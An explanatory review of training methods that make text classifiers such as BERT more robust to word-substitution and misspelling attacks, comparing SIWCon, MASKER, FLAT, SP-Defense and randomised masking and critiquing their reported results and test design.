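Zhan and colleagues trained each of the three models on MR, SST2 and IMDB in four ways: with SIWCon, with adversarial training, with both and with neither. They then attacked 600 random test texts with TextFooler and with DeepWordBug, which also ranks words by influence but misspells them instead of replacing them with synonyms. For adversarial training, they altered 10% of the training texts with the attack they would later test against. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over the three datasets.

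| Model and attack | Ordinary | Ordinary + SIWCon | Adversarial | Adversarial + SIWCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, DeepWordBug | 2.9% | 16.9% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| Recurrent, TextFooler | 0.2% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional, DeepWordBug | 9.2% | 19.0% | 48.2% | 56.7% |
| Convolutional, TextFooler | 4.4% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| BERT, DeepWordBug | 15.6% | 38.2% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| BERT, TextFooler | 8.8% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 39.7% |

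The SIWCon paper reports that the method raised average accuracy under attack from 6.85% to 17.45% with ordinary training, and from 33.63% to 40.98% with adversarial training. The paper's individual results average 17.85% and 41.09%, so the reported averages slightly understate the gains.

The largest gains came from BERT on MR. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 8.33% to 30.67%, which lowered the attack success rate from about 90% to 64%. Under DeepWordBug, it rose from 9.67% to 60.33%. These two results account for more than a third of the total gain with ordinary training. Across the 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the median gain was about 7 points, compared with a mean of 11. Averaged over the three datasets, TextFooler still flipped more than three quarters of BERT's correct predictions when the model was trained with SIWCon.

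With ordinary training, SIWCon gained 15.5 points on average against DeepWordBug and 6.5 against TextFooler. The difference is probably related to SIWCon's training on deletions. DeepWordBug misspells words, and a model often does not recognise a misspelled word, so the effect is much like deleting it. TextFooler replaces a word with another that has its own influence, which SIWCon's training does not imitate. Flattening should therefore help less against word substitution than against misspelling.

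Clean accuracy fell slightly. Zhan and colleagues report an average loss of 0.97 points with ordinary training and 0.36 with adversarial training, but their individual results for ordinary training give a net loss of only 0.34 points. The largest single loss was 1.8 points, for BERT on MR, and the same model gained 22 points under TextFooler.

One reason to be careful with the smaller differences is that results vary between training runs. With ordinary training, SIWCon never uses the attack, so a single trained model could have been tested against both DeepWordBug and TextFooler. But the paper lists different clean accuracies for the two, such as 76.32% and 78.55% for the recurrent network on IMDB, so the researchers seem to have trained a separate model for each. If so, two runs of the same recipe differed by 2.2 points, several times the average drop in clean accuracy caused by the method.

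The other reason is the number of texts. Zhan and colleagues state that their results are averages of five runs, but all except two of the 72 accuracies under attack are multiples of a third of a percentage point, after rounding. Averages of five runs on 600 texts could fall on any thirtieth of a point, and would rarely fall on thirds this consistently. A single run on 300 texts would produce this pattern. If the figures come from such a run, a result near 30% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and many of the individual gains are too small to be certain. The overall improvement is much more certain, because SIWCon raised accuracy under attack in all 36 comparisons.

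### How much comes from choosing the words

SIWCon trains the model to tolerate missing words, and it chooses which words to delete by their influence. To separate the two effects, Zhan and colleagues trained BERT on MR with the same contrastive loss but deleted words at random.

| BERT on MR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Influence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug: ordinary training | 86.12% | 9.67% | 0.046 |
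| DeepWordBug: random deletion | 86.49% | 38.67% | 0.021 |
| DeepWordBug: SIWCon | 85.46% | 60.33% | 0.015 |
| TextFooler: ordinary training | 86.12% | 8.33% | 0.046 |
| TextFooler: random deletion | 85.45% | 22.34% | 0.024 |
| TextFooler: SIWCon | 84.31% | 30.67% | 0.016 |

The influence gap compares deleting the most influential words first with deleting the least influential first, and a smaller gap means flatter influence.

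Random deletion alone, which never measures a word's influence, gave 57% of SIWCon's gain under DeepWordBug and 63% under TextFooler. It also produced 81% and 73%, respectively, of SIWCon's narrowing of the influence gap. This agrees with the linear case, where random deletion during training also evens out the weights.

Choosing the words by influence rather than at random added 22 points under DeepWordBug and 8 under TextFooler, but lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The 8-point gain is probably real, though not by a wide margin if the test used only 300 texts. Random deletion also takes less computation because it skips the backward pass that scores the words. A defender could reasonably try it first and add the influence ranking only if the extra robustness is worth the computation.

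The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gain comes from the contrastive loss and how much from deletion, because both versions use that loss. Training on shortened texts with their original labels and no contrastive loss would test this, and so would dropping one pull term at a time, but Zhan and colleagues report neither test. They also ran the random version only on BERT and MR, the combination where SIWCon did best, so the results may differ for other models and datasets.

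### Flatness and robustness in the same results

SIWCon narrowed the influence gap in every comparison. The average gap fell from 0.056 to 0.037 with ordinary training and from 0.046 to 0.028 with adversarial training. The adversarial-training average excludes the convolutional network on SST2 under TextFooler, because the published figures for that case are inconsistent. Zhan and colleagues conclude that models are more robust when words have similar influence, because gaps fell as accuracy under attack rose.

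The size of the changes gives some support for this. Across the 18 comparisons with ordinary training, the rank correlation between how much the gap narrowed and how much robustness improved is about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Across the 17 usable comparisons with adversarial training, it is about 0.4. Models that SIWCon flattened more tended to gain more robustness, but with many exceptions. For the convolutional network on IMDB, the gap narrowed by 0.036 under TextFooler, one of the largest changes, but accuracy under attack rose by only 4 points.

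Adversarial training is a better test, because it makes models more robust without trying to flatten word influence. The table shows the influence gap, then accuracy under attack, for seven of the 18 combinations.

| Model, data and attack | Ordinary | Ordinary + SIWCon | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR, DeepWordBug | 0.046, 9.67% | 0.015, 60.33% | 0.025, 68.33% |
| BERT, MR, TextFooler | 0.046, 8.33% | 0.016, 30.67% | 0.026, 34.67% |
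| Recurrent, SST2, DeepWordBug | 0.061, 4.67% | 0.054, 12.00% | 0.072, 46.33% |
| BERT, IMDB, DeepWordBug | 0.036, 12.33% | 0.015, 22.33% | 0.048, 51.67% |
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 0.036, 5.67% | 0.031, 10.33% | 0.043, 31.33% |
| Recurrent, IMDB, DeepWordBug | 0.064, 0.30% | 0.007, 15.67% | 0.059, 47.67% |
| Recurrent, IMDB, TextFooler | 0.064, 0.00% | 0.019, 8.33% | 0.031, 0.33% |

The results for BERT on MR fit the theory well, since both defences cut the gap by at least 43% and made the model much more robust. The results for the recurrent network on SST2 do not, because adversarial training raised its accuracy under DeepWordBug by 42 points while the gap widened from 0.061 to 0.072. BERT on IMDB also gained 39 points under DeepWordBug and 26 under TextFooler while its gap widened. For the recurrent network on IMDB, adversarial training halved the gap but left accuracy under TextFooler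 at 0.33%.

The SIWCon model was flatter than the adversarially trained model in 14 of the 18 combinations, but less robust in 11 of those 14. This shows that a model can become robust without becoming flatter, and that comparing influence gaps is a poor way to choose between two training methods. It does not show that SIWCon is the worse defence against an unknown attack, because adversarial training had the advantage of using examples from the attack in the test.

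Comparing kinds of model also suggests that a narrower influence gap does not always make a model more robust. After ordinary training, the convolutional network had a wider gap than the recurrent network on all three datasets, but it kept more of its accuracy under both attacks on each one. This is weaker evidence, because the gap is measured as an area, and Edin and colleagues found that such areas are hard to compare across models.

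A nearly flat model can also remain easy to attack. SIWCon cut the recurrent network's gap on IMDB to 0.007, about a ninth of its original size, but DeepWordBug still flipped about 80% of the labels that the network got right. The average fall in probability was 0.048 when the most influential words were removed first and 0.041 when the least influential were. The gap shrank partly because the second figure had risen from 0.006, meaning the least influential words now mattered more. An attacker who can change many words can still combine their small effects.

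The same thing happened more generally when Zhan and colleagues added SIWCon to adversarial training. On average, leaving out the same unusable combination, the fall from deleting the most influential words first hardly changed, from 0.067 to 0.065, while the fall from deleting the least influential first rose from 0.022 to 0.037. The gap narrowed mainly because uninfluential words gained influence. With ordinary training, SIWCon worked as its designers intended. The fall from deleting the most influential words first decreased from 0.081 to 0.060, and the fall from deleting the least influential first hardly changed, from 0.025 to 0.023. A defender should therefore report both figures, because the gap can narrow without the influence of words becoming small.

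The gap also somewhat favours SIWCon, because it is measured by ranking words by gradient norm and deleting up to 40% of them, which is almost exactly what SIWCon does in training. TextFooler ranks words by the effect of deleting them and then replaces them, so a model could do well on the gap without its word influence becoming much flatter under TextFooler's ranking.

Zhan and colleagues add some visual evidence from BERT on MR. In one example, deleting a few influential words moved the ordinary model's sentence representation close to that of an attacked version of the text. The SIWCon model's representation moved more gradually and stayed away from the attacked one. In several other reviews, it took more deletions of influential words to change the SIWCon model's label. These cases illustrate how the method is supposed to work, but a handful of reviews can't show how often it does. Other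 plots show the loss changing more smoothly with SIWCon. They are made by shifting the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about changes to words.

### Research since SIWCon

SIWCon seems to have had no independent replication or direct successor from 2024 to October 2026, so all the figures for the method come from the team that designed it. The newest model they tested, BERT, dates from 2018, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a large language model set up as a classifier.

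*SemRoDe* (2024) uses a different regulariser, which brings the representations of clean and altered texts into the same distribution. BERT trained this way on altered texts from TextFooler kept 67.6% accuracy on MR under a white-box attack, compared with 58.6% after ordinary adversarial training on the same texts, with no loss of clean accuracy. These numbers are not comparable with SIWCon's because the attacks differ. Unlike SIWCon, SemRoDe needs altered texts for training.

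*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes two common types of text regulariser. One gives synonyms similar embeddings, and the other trains the model to make similar predictions for original and altered texts. Flattening does neither. The paper criticises regularisers for typically being specific to one kind of attack. This criticism applies less to SIWCon, which uses no attacks in training and improved accuracy against both misspellings and substitutions. With BERT on MR, Zhan and colleagues also found gains against BAE, TextBugger and PWWS.

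A replication could use standard models and attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) still tests its defence on convolutional networks, recurrent networks and BERT, using attacks that include TextFooler and PWWS, and compares it with eleven other defences on BERT. A researcher could add SIWCon and the random-deletion version to a similar comparison.

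*DiffuseDef* (2024) provides the closest thing to independent evidence on the link between flatness and robustness. Its defence adds noise to a model's internal representation of a text, removes the noise, and combines several of the results. The paper measured the influence of every word in the AG News test set by deletion and recorded the highest value in each text. Fewer texts had a word with very high influence with DiffuseDef than with a model trained with FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training. The paper argues that this makes vulnerable words harder for an attacker to find.

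DiffuseDef does not train for flat influence, so this result is some evidence that robust models tend to have flatter influence. But averaging over several noisy copies could make a model less sensitive to any change in the text, whether a deletion or a substitution. Lower influence would then be a side effect of robustness, not its cause. The comparison also covers only the most influential word in each text, and the random-order experiments by Yoo and colleagues suggest that making this word harder to find would by itself weaken an attack by only a few points.

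## Choosing among other training methods that weaken single words

SIWCon trains a model to tolerate the loss of any word in a text. Other training methods also try to stop a few words from determining a prediction, but they act on only some of the words or on the links between words. MASKER hides keywords, adversarial self-attention cuts links, FLAT gives a word and its replacement the same importance, and SP-Defense trains on texts with one word swapped. Only FLAT and SP-Defense were tested against word-substitution attacks, and none of the four teams measured how evenly influence was spread across words after training.

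### Hiding keywords

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, describe a classifier that has to recognise texts about the company Apple. If most of the training texts contain "Apple", the model can learn to look for that word and nothing else. It may then accept "I ate an apple this morning" and miss a sentence about Tim Cook that doesn't name the company. Their method, masked keyword regularisation, trains the model to use the surrounding words as well:

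1. The defender trains a BERT classifier in the ordinary way.
2. The training program scores each word by its attention, the weight with which BERT draws on the word when it builds the representation of the text. It averages the scores within each text, adds them up over all the texts, and keeps the highest-scoring words as keywords. It keeps ten times as many keywords as there are categories, so 20 for a task with two categories.
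3. In one copy of each training text, it hides each keyword with a probability of 50% and trains a new model to fill in the hidden keywords.
4. In another copy, it hides each of the other words with a probability of 90% and trains the new model to give every category the same probability.

Suppose the keywords in the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" are "thin" and "wonderful". Step 3 might hide "wonderful", and the model would have to predict it from the other words. Step 4 hides about six of the seven words that aren't keywords, which might leave only "thin", "acting" and "wonderful". The model should then rate positive and negative as equally likely.

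The full objective is

loss = ordinary loss + λ₁ × keyword loss + λ₂ × uncertainty loss

The keyword loss is small when the model gives the hidden keywords a high probability. For C categories, the uncertainty loss is

uncertainty loss = (1/C) × sum over categories of ln[(1/C) / P(category | text with context hidden)]

With two categories, this is 0 if the model gives each 50%, 0.02 if it gives one 60%, and 0.51 if it gives one 90%. Moon and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.001, and lowered λ₂ to 0.0001 when they tested the model on a different kind of text from its training text.

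Steps 3 and 4 treat incomplete texts differently from SIWCon. SIWCon trains the model to keep its prediction when influential words are missing, while step 4 trains it to give up its prediction when little but the keywords remains. Feng and colleagues similarly trained models to be uncertain about heavily shortened texts.

MASKER limits only how much a fixed list of keywords can affect a prediction on their own, so a word outside the list can still decide it. It might even give an attacker more options, because a model that needs both the keywords and their context resembles the "and" model that Edin and colleagues invented, where removing either part lowers the output. This extra risk may be small in practice, because MASKER trains the model to be uncertain only when about 90% of the context is missing, and attackers rarely change that much.

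Moon and colleagues tested MASKER on unfamiliar data, not on attacks. In one test, they trained BERT on reviews from a quarter of 50 Amazon product categories and measured the chance that it was more confident about a random review from a familiar category than about one from an unfamiliar category. In another, they trained it to tell positive from negative food reviews and measured its accuracy on sentences from film reviews. Every model in the table makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of its categories, which makes it easier to reject a text that fits none of them.

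| Training | Telling familiar from unfamiliar reviews | Accuracy on film sentences after training on food reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 64.6% |
| Random words as keywords, filling in only | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Random words as keywords, uncertainty only | 81.5% | 79.5% |
| Keywords chosen by attention, filling in only | 83.3% | 75.6% |
| Keywords chosen by attention, uncertainty only | 82.6% | 75.8% |
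| Keywords chosen by attention, both (MASKER) | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Choosing keywords by attention clearly helped the model recognise unfamiliar reviews, but it made little difference for film sentences, where the uncertainty loss with random keywords did almost as well as the full method. In Zhan and colleagues' tests of SIWCon, deleting random words similarly gave more than half of the gain. A defender should therefore compare any method that selects words with a version that picks them at random.

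Moon and colleagues also trained a model on texts with hidden keywords and the original labels, without asking it to fill in the keywords, and it did worse than MASKER. Zhan and colleagues did not test the equivalent for SIWCon, so this is the nearest evidence on whether deletion is enough by itself, although Moon and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar data instead of attacks.

The other idea was to push the model's attention weights directly towards being equal for all words. This lowered both accuracy and the ability to recognise unfamiliar texts, though Moon and colleagues give no figures. Attention is also not the same as influence, since a model can give a word high attention without the word changing its prediction. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about forcing a model to treat every word alike.

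Suppressing keywords too strongly can also lower accuracy. Moon and colleagues compared MASKER with an older method that trains a model to correct the errors of a second, keyword-dependent model. With BERT on three review datasets, the older method lowered accuracy on text like the training data by 0.7 to 2.2 points, while MASKER changed it by at most 0.2 points. They explain that keywords are often useful evidence, so removing their effect loses information.

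### Cutting links between words

Each layer of BERT rewrites a word's vector as a weighted average of information from all the words in the text. The weights, called attention scores, add up to 1 for each word. *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) adds a small network to each layer that chooses some of these scores and sets them to zero. The remaining scores grow so that they again add up to 1.

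Their example is the phrase "a smile on your face" from a film review, where "smile" alone suggests a positive label. Suppose "on" has an attention score of 0.5 for "smile", 0.3 for "your", and 0.1 each for "a" and "face". If the network cuts the link to "smile", the other scores double to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and "on" draws its information mainly from "your".

In each training step, the program runs the text through the model with all its links, and again with the chosen links cut. It then compares the two sets of probabilities:

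loss = ordinary loss + divergence between the two predictions + τ × number of links cut

Training changes the classifier to lower the first two terms, so that it predicts the labels correctly and gives the same answer when links are cut. It changes the cutting network to raise the divergence while cutting as few links as possible. A smaller τ lets the network cut more. The program reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the cutting network, so one backward pass can train both. Computing the divergence requires neither labels nor altered texts.

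Wu and colleagues tested BERT on ordinary tasks and on three fixed collections of deliberately difficult examples. They did not run a word-substitution attack.

| Test | BERT | BERT with adversarial self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| Average score on seven ordinary tasks | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| Sentence pairs written to mislead models (ANLI) | 48.0% | 50.4% |
| Question pairs with scrambled words (PAWS-QQP) | 81.7% | 87.7% |
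| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.7% | 40.8% |

The largest gain is on PAWS-QQP, which is relevant here because a model cannot solve these pairs by checking which words they contain. But the examples are the same for every model, and attacks that search for one particular model's weaknesses are usually much harder to resist. The gains were also smaller for DeBERTa, a stronger model, at 0.3 to 1.1 points.

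Cutting links at random gave much of the benefit here too, reaching 86.1% on PAWS-QQP, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 6.0 for the trained network. Results varied by more than a point between runs, so the trained network's advantage on this test is uncertain, but it also beat random cuts on the other two tests that Wu and colleagues used for this comparison. Always cutting the links with the highest attention scores gave 84.6%, the worst result of all the methods they tried. Training that weakens only the strongest words may therefore help less than training that looks for the cuts that change the prediction most.

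The method aims to make the model rely less on keywords, but it does not clearly even out their influence. Wu and colleagues show the attention scores for the sarcastic sentence "it has all the excitement of eating oatmeal". The ordinary model gave many words high scores and got the label wrong. The model trained with their method concentrated its attention on fewer words, mainly "excitement", "eating" and "oatmeal", and got it right. This is weak evidence that the method does not flatten word influence, since it covers only one sentence and one small part of one layer. Wu and colleagues add that on sentences without obvious keywords, their model may pick out none and use the whole sentence.

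The cutting network also gives some indirect evidence about how concentrated influence is in different tasks. It needed to cut a smaller share of links to mislead a model on sentiment than on finding names in a text or answering questions about a passage. Wu and colleagues think this is because a few specific words are enough to mislead a sentiment classifier. If so, sentiment tasks, which Zhan and colleagues used to test SIWCon, have more concentration to remove.

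Wu and colleagues describe their implementation as having no training overhead, but in their own measurements, training took about twice as long as usual for texts of 512 tokens. Two versions of adversarial training on embeddings took three to four times as long.

### Matching a word with its replacement

Chen and Ji (2022) argue in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* that a robust model should label the original text and the altered text correctly for the same reasons. In one of their examples, an adversarially trained convolutional network labelled "a very bad sign" as negative but "a very wicked sign" as positive. It treated "bad" and "wicked" as evidence for opposite labels.

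Their method, FLAT, is short for feature-level adversarial training, and despite its name it does not flatten influence. It gives each word in the vocabulary a single importance score between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from the word's embedding. The score is the same in every text, unlike the word's influence. Training takes these steps:

1. The defender trains a model in the ordinary way.
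2. The defender attacks the training texts with TextFooler or PWWS and collects the altered texts that fool the model.
3. The program trains the model on the original and altered texts, both with the correct label. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and hides it otherwise.
4. It also penalises any difference between the scores of a replaced word and its replacement.
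5. The defender attacks the new model and repeats the process, three to five times in all.

The objective is

loss = ordinary loss on original and altered texts − β × entropy of the masks + γ × sum over replaced words of |score of old word − score of new word|

The masks are the random decisions to keep or hide words. Their entropy is highest when every score is 0.5, so this term pulls the scores of words that don't help the classifier towards 0.5. The ordinary loss raises the scores of a few useful words close to 1. If "bad" has a score of 0.95 and "wicked" has 0.40, the last term adds 0.55γ to the loss. It adds nothing once the scores are equal. The trained model multiplies each word's embedding by its score when it classifies a text.

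FLAT equalises importance only between a word and its substitutes, and still trains the model to rely on a small number of important words. An important word can remain highly influential as long as its replacement has the same importance and supports the same label. Unlike SIWCon, FLAT addresses the word the attacker inserts.

The table gives BERT's accuracy when Chen and Ji attacked it with TextFooler. The adversarially trained models had the same number of rounds of attack and training as FLAT.

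| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST2) | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% |
| News (AG News) | 11.8% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Questions sorted into six types (TREC) | 37.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

FLAT was 7 points better than adversarial training on average. It also did better against attacks not used in training. When Chen and Ji trained four kinds of model on altered texts from TextFooler and attacked them on SST2 with six other methods, FLAT beat adversarial training in all 24 cases. Accuracy under attack was often still very low. Under CLARE, BERT's accuracy was 5.3% with FLAT and 1.0% with adversarial training.

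To test the two additional terms in the objective, they trained a recurrent network on SST2 with one or both removed. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks was 17.8% with both terms, 10.0% without the matching term, 8.2% without the entropy term, and 8.4% with neither. Without the entropy term, the importance scores all drift close to 1, so the matching term has little difference left to remove.

The last of these figures is a reason for caution, because FLAT with neither term should be almost the same as adversarial training, which scored 12.4% for the same network, dataset and attack in the main results. The four-point gap may be ordinary variation between runs, since every figure comes from a single run per setting. The 1.6-point advantage on news therefore means little by itself, but the 15-point advantage on TREC is probably real.

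Chen and Ji also tested whether it is enough to give synonyms the same importance without using information from attacks. They sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 50 groups with similar embeddings, gave all the words in a group the same mask, and trained a convolutional network on AG News. Its accuracy under TextFooler was between 1.2% and 1.9%, lower than the 8.7% of the ordinary network in their main results. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at about 91%. They concluded that importance has to be learned from the model's weaknesses.

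This experiment rules out less than it seems to. The AG News vocabulary had 21,821 words, so even 50 groups contain an average of 436 words each, far more than any set of synonyms. The mask also has no sign, so "bad" and "wicked" can both score 0.9 while the network counts one against a film and the other in its favour. Li and Vorobeychik merged interchangeable words into a single feature of a spam filter, which gave the words the same weight and sign, and this often worked. A fairer test for neural classifiers would give small groups of real synonyms the same embedding.

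In the recurrent network trained on SST2, a word's learned importance correlated only weakly (0.09) with how often TextFooler had replaced it. This suggests that a fixed score for each word poorly predicts which words an attacker changes, perhaps because the attacker ranks words by their influence in each text.

### Training on single-word swaps

*Single Word Change is All You Need*, which introduced the single-word flip capability, also proposes a defence called SP-Defense. The researchers continue to train a finished classifier on texts in which one word is different but the label stays the same. They choose the new word in three ways:

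- **Random:** the program replaces a random word with a random word from the classifier's vocabulary.
- **Gradient-chosen:** the program picks the word and replacement that it expects to do the most damage.
- **Class-typical:** the program replaces a random word with one that occurs at least 2.7 times as often in texts of some other category. These words need not be in the classifier's vocabulary, so this also prepares it for attackers who use a different one.

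To choose a swap by gradient, the program uses the first-order estimate from Roth and colleagues to predict how each replacement would change the logarithm of the correct label's probability. If that probability is 90%, its logarithm is −0.11. A replacement with an estimated change of −0.80 would lower the logarithm to −0.91, which corresponds to a probability of about 40%. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every possible replacement at every position in the text.

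Half of each training batch consists of texts with gradient-chosen swaps. For the other half, the program chooses at random among unaltered texts, random swaps and class-typical swaps. The researchers trained each classifier for 20,000 batches in the ordinary way and then for another 20,000 with SP-Defense.

SP-Defense does not check that a new word preserves the meaning. If it replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a positive review, the model is still trained to label the review positive. This teaches the model to give less weight to any single word that conflicts with the rest of the text, including words that should change the label. SP-Defense is therefore closer to flattening than FLAT is, and it limits the influence of the inserted word as well as the removed one. But it mostly affects the swaps selected by the gradient, and it does not explicitly limit the influence of every word.

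The researchers attacked the trained classifiers with their own one-word attack. They compared SP-Defense with training on random swaps alone and with A2T, a form of adversarial training that uses a fast gradient-based attack. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The table shows attack success rates, so lower figures are better.

| Model and dataset | Undefended | Random swaps | A2T | SP-Defense |
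|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news (AG News) | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| BERT, film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT, film sentences (SST2) | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| BERT, hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| DistilBERT, news (AG News) | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews (MR) | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| DistilBERT, film sentences (SST2) | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
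| DistilBERT, hate speech | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |

SP-Defense lowered the attack success rate by an average of 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 points for DistilBERT. The best of the eight results was for BERT on news, where accuracy under attack, calculated from the attack success rate and clean accuracy, rose from about 16% to about 63%. The gain was much smaller on SST2, where SP-Defense was hardly better than A2T.

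SP-Defense did not help DistilBERT on film reviews. The undefended classifier may have been unusually hard to attack by chance. The attack succeeded against it 20 percentage points less often than against BERT on the same reviews, and random swaps and A2T both made DistilBERT easier to attack. Alternatively, any further training may have weakened this classifier, with SP-Defense only making up for the loss. Repeating the training several times would distinguish between these explanations.

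The same case shows how a broad measure of robustness can improve without stopping an attack. For DistilBERT on film reviews, SP-Defense raised the researchers' robustness measure, the share of text-and-word pairs that cannot produce a flip, from 85.6% to 99.8% on training texts but only from 72.7% to 79.6% on test texts. About a fifth of the pairs could still flip a test text, and an attacker who tries the 50 strongest words needs only one of them to work.

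SP-Defense also gave some protection against attacks that can change several words. The success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE fell in 20 of 24 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, probably because many of their successful attacks change only one word.

### Voting over masked copies

The figures for all these methods hold only for the attacks that the researchers tried. Randomised masking, by contrast, offers a guarantee against every attack that changes up to a certain number of words. It makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. *RobustMask* (2025) explains that this works because, if an attacker has changed only a few words and each copy hides many, few copies are likely to contain all the changed words. The paper extends the method from classifiers to models that rank search results.

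A simple version of the guarantee follows from counting. Suppose a news item has L words, the attacker changes d of them, and each copy shows k words. The share of copies that show none of the changed words is

share unaffected = C(L − d, k) / C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 44 words, of which each copy shows four, changing five words leaves 61% of the copies unaffected. The attacker can therefore take at most 39% of the votes from the correct label. If that label had more than 89% of the votes for the original text, it still has a majority, whichever words the attacker changed and whatever the replacements were.

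This strictly limits the influence of single words. In the example, each word appears in only 9% of the copies, so replacing one word can shift the vote by at most 9 percentage points. The limit also applies to inserted words, including ones the model has never seen, whereas SIWCon and gradient-norm penalties can't guarantee this.

*MaskPure* (2024) reports results on AG News for RanMASK, an earlier version of the method by Zeng and colleagues. The last column gives the largest number of changed words at which more than half of the texts are still guaranteed to get the correct label.

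| Share of words hidden | Accuracy | Changes guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

These guarantees are tighter than the simple count would allow, because the methods also estimate how many of the affected copies would still vote correctly. The guarantees depend on vote shares estimated by sampling. Even so, five changes are well below the thirteen that Li, Xu and colleagues allow an attacker on an average news item. With thirteen changes and four visible words, only 23% of the copies would be unaffected, so the simple count could guarantee nothing. The protection also needs more computation for every text, because the classifier has to label all the copies.

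### What each method needs

All five methods need labelled training texts for the ordinary loss, and the table lists what else each one needs. The estimates of training computation count forward and backward passes and assume that a masked text takes as long to process as a complete one. Changes in clean accuracy are for BERT, except in the last row.

| Method | Labels and attack examples for the added part | Extra computation | Best suited to | Change in clean accuracy |
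|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASKER | Neither, once an ordinary model has supplied the keywords | About seven times ordinary training, including that first model | Unfamiliar topics and kinds of text | 0 to −0.2 points on three review datasets |
| Adversarial self-attention | Neither | About twice ordinary training | Difficult sentence pairs; no evidence on substitution attacks | +0.9 on SST-2 |
| FLAT | Labels and altered texts | Three to five rounds of attack and retraining | Synonym substitution by a known attack | +1.1 to −1.2 on four datasets |
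| SP-Defense | Labels, but no outside attack | About 2.5 times ordinary training | Changes to a single word | +0.6 to −1.3 on four datasets |
| Randomised masking (RanMASK) | Neither | One pass for each copy, for every text it labels | Any attack that changes very few words | From 96.2% down to 91.1% as it hides more words |

Clean accuracy matters little in choosing among the four training methods, because none lowered it by more than 1.3 points on the datasets in the table. Computation matters more, especially for FLAT. Jin and colleagues measured 166 queries per text for TextFooler on one-sentence reviews. At that rate, attacking the 6,920 training sentences of SST2 once takes about 1.1 million queries, and FLAT repeats the attack three to five times. To save computation, Chen and Ji attacked only 10,000 training texts from each of IMDB and AG News.

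FLAT best suits a defender who expects attackers to use synonyms from a familiar source and who can run the queries it requires. SP-Defense is the better choice when the main worry is a single damaging word, such as "online" in business news, or when attacking the training texts is impractical. MASKER makes sense if the classifier will handle unfamiliar kinds of text, but it would need testing against attacks before anyone relied on it for robustness. Adversarial self-attention would need the same testing, although its small gains in ordinary accuracy may be enough to justify the extra computation.

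The published figures are too inconsistent to rank FLAT against SP-Defense, even where the model, dataset and attack are nominally the same. Chen and Ji report that an undefended BERT kept 11.8% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler. The figures in *Single Word Change is All You Need* imply about 33% for the same combination, partly because its researchers counted an attack as successful only if the altered text had a similarity score above 0.8. This 21-point difference between two undefended models is larger than most of the gains from the defences. Anyone choosing between the methods would need to train a model with each on their own data and attack both models under the same rules.

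## Judging whether a flattened model resists attack

Published accuracies for undefended models under attack differ between papers on film reviews as well as on news. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports that an ordinary BERT classifier kept 3.9% accuracy under TextFooler on MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports 21.0% for the same model, dataset and attack. Both teams used the default settings of the same attack software. A test of a flattened model therefore needs an undefended model trained alongside it.

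### Setting up the test

1. The defender trains an undefended model, a flattened model and a simpler rival, such as a model trained with random deletion, on the same data. Each recipe gets at least three training runs with different random seeds.
2. Before seeing any results, the defender fixes the limits on the attacker, including the query budget.
3. The defender draws one random sample of test texts and attacks every model on that sample.
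4. The defender corrects each model's confidence, as described below, and attacks it again.
5. The defender reports clean accuracy on the whole test set beside accuracy under attack, along with the share of words changed and the queries used.

The four limits that Li and colleagues impose are a reasonable default. They chose them by running five attacks on an undefended BERT and varying one limit at a time. Accuracy fell as the attacker got more candidates per word, but hardly changed beyond 50, so they capped candidates at 50. Their limit of 50 queries per word lets a greedy attacker try every candidate for every word about once.

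The defence should also have no access to the attacker's list of synonyms, since a real defender would not have it. When Li and colleagues gave the list to three defences that train on synonyms, the defences' accuracy on news items attacked with TextFooler rose by 11 to 16 points. Flattening doesn't use synonyms, so comparing it with defences that have the list would make it look worse than it is.

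### How much a result varies by chance

If a model labels a share p of n attacked texts correctly, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 600 texts and 20% accuracy, this is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/600) = 0.032, or about 3.2 points either way.

| Texts attacked | Margin at 20% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 600 | ±3.2 points |
| 1,000 (the sample that Li and colleagues use) | ±2.5 points |
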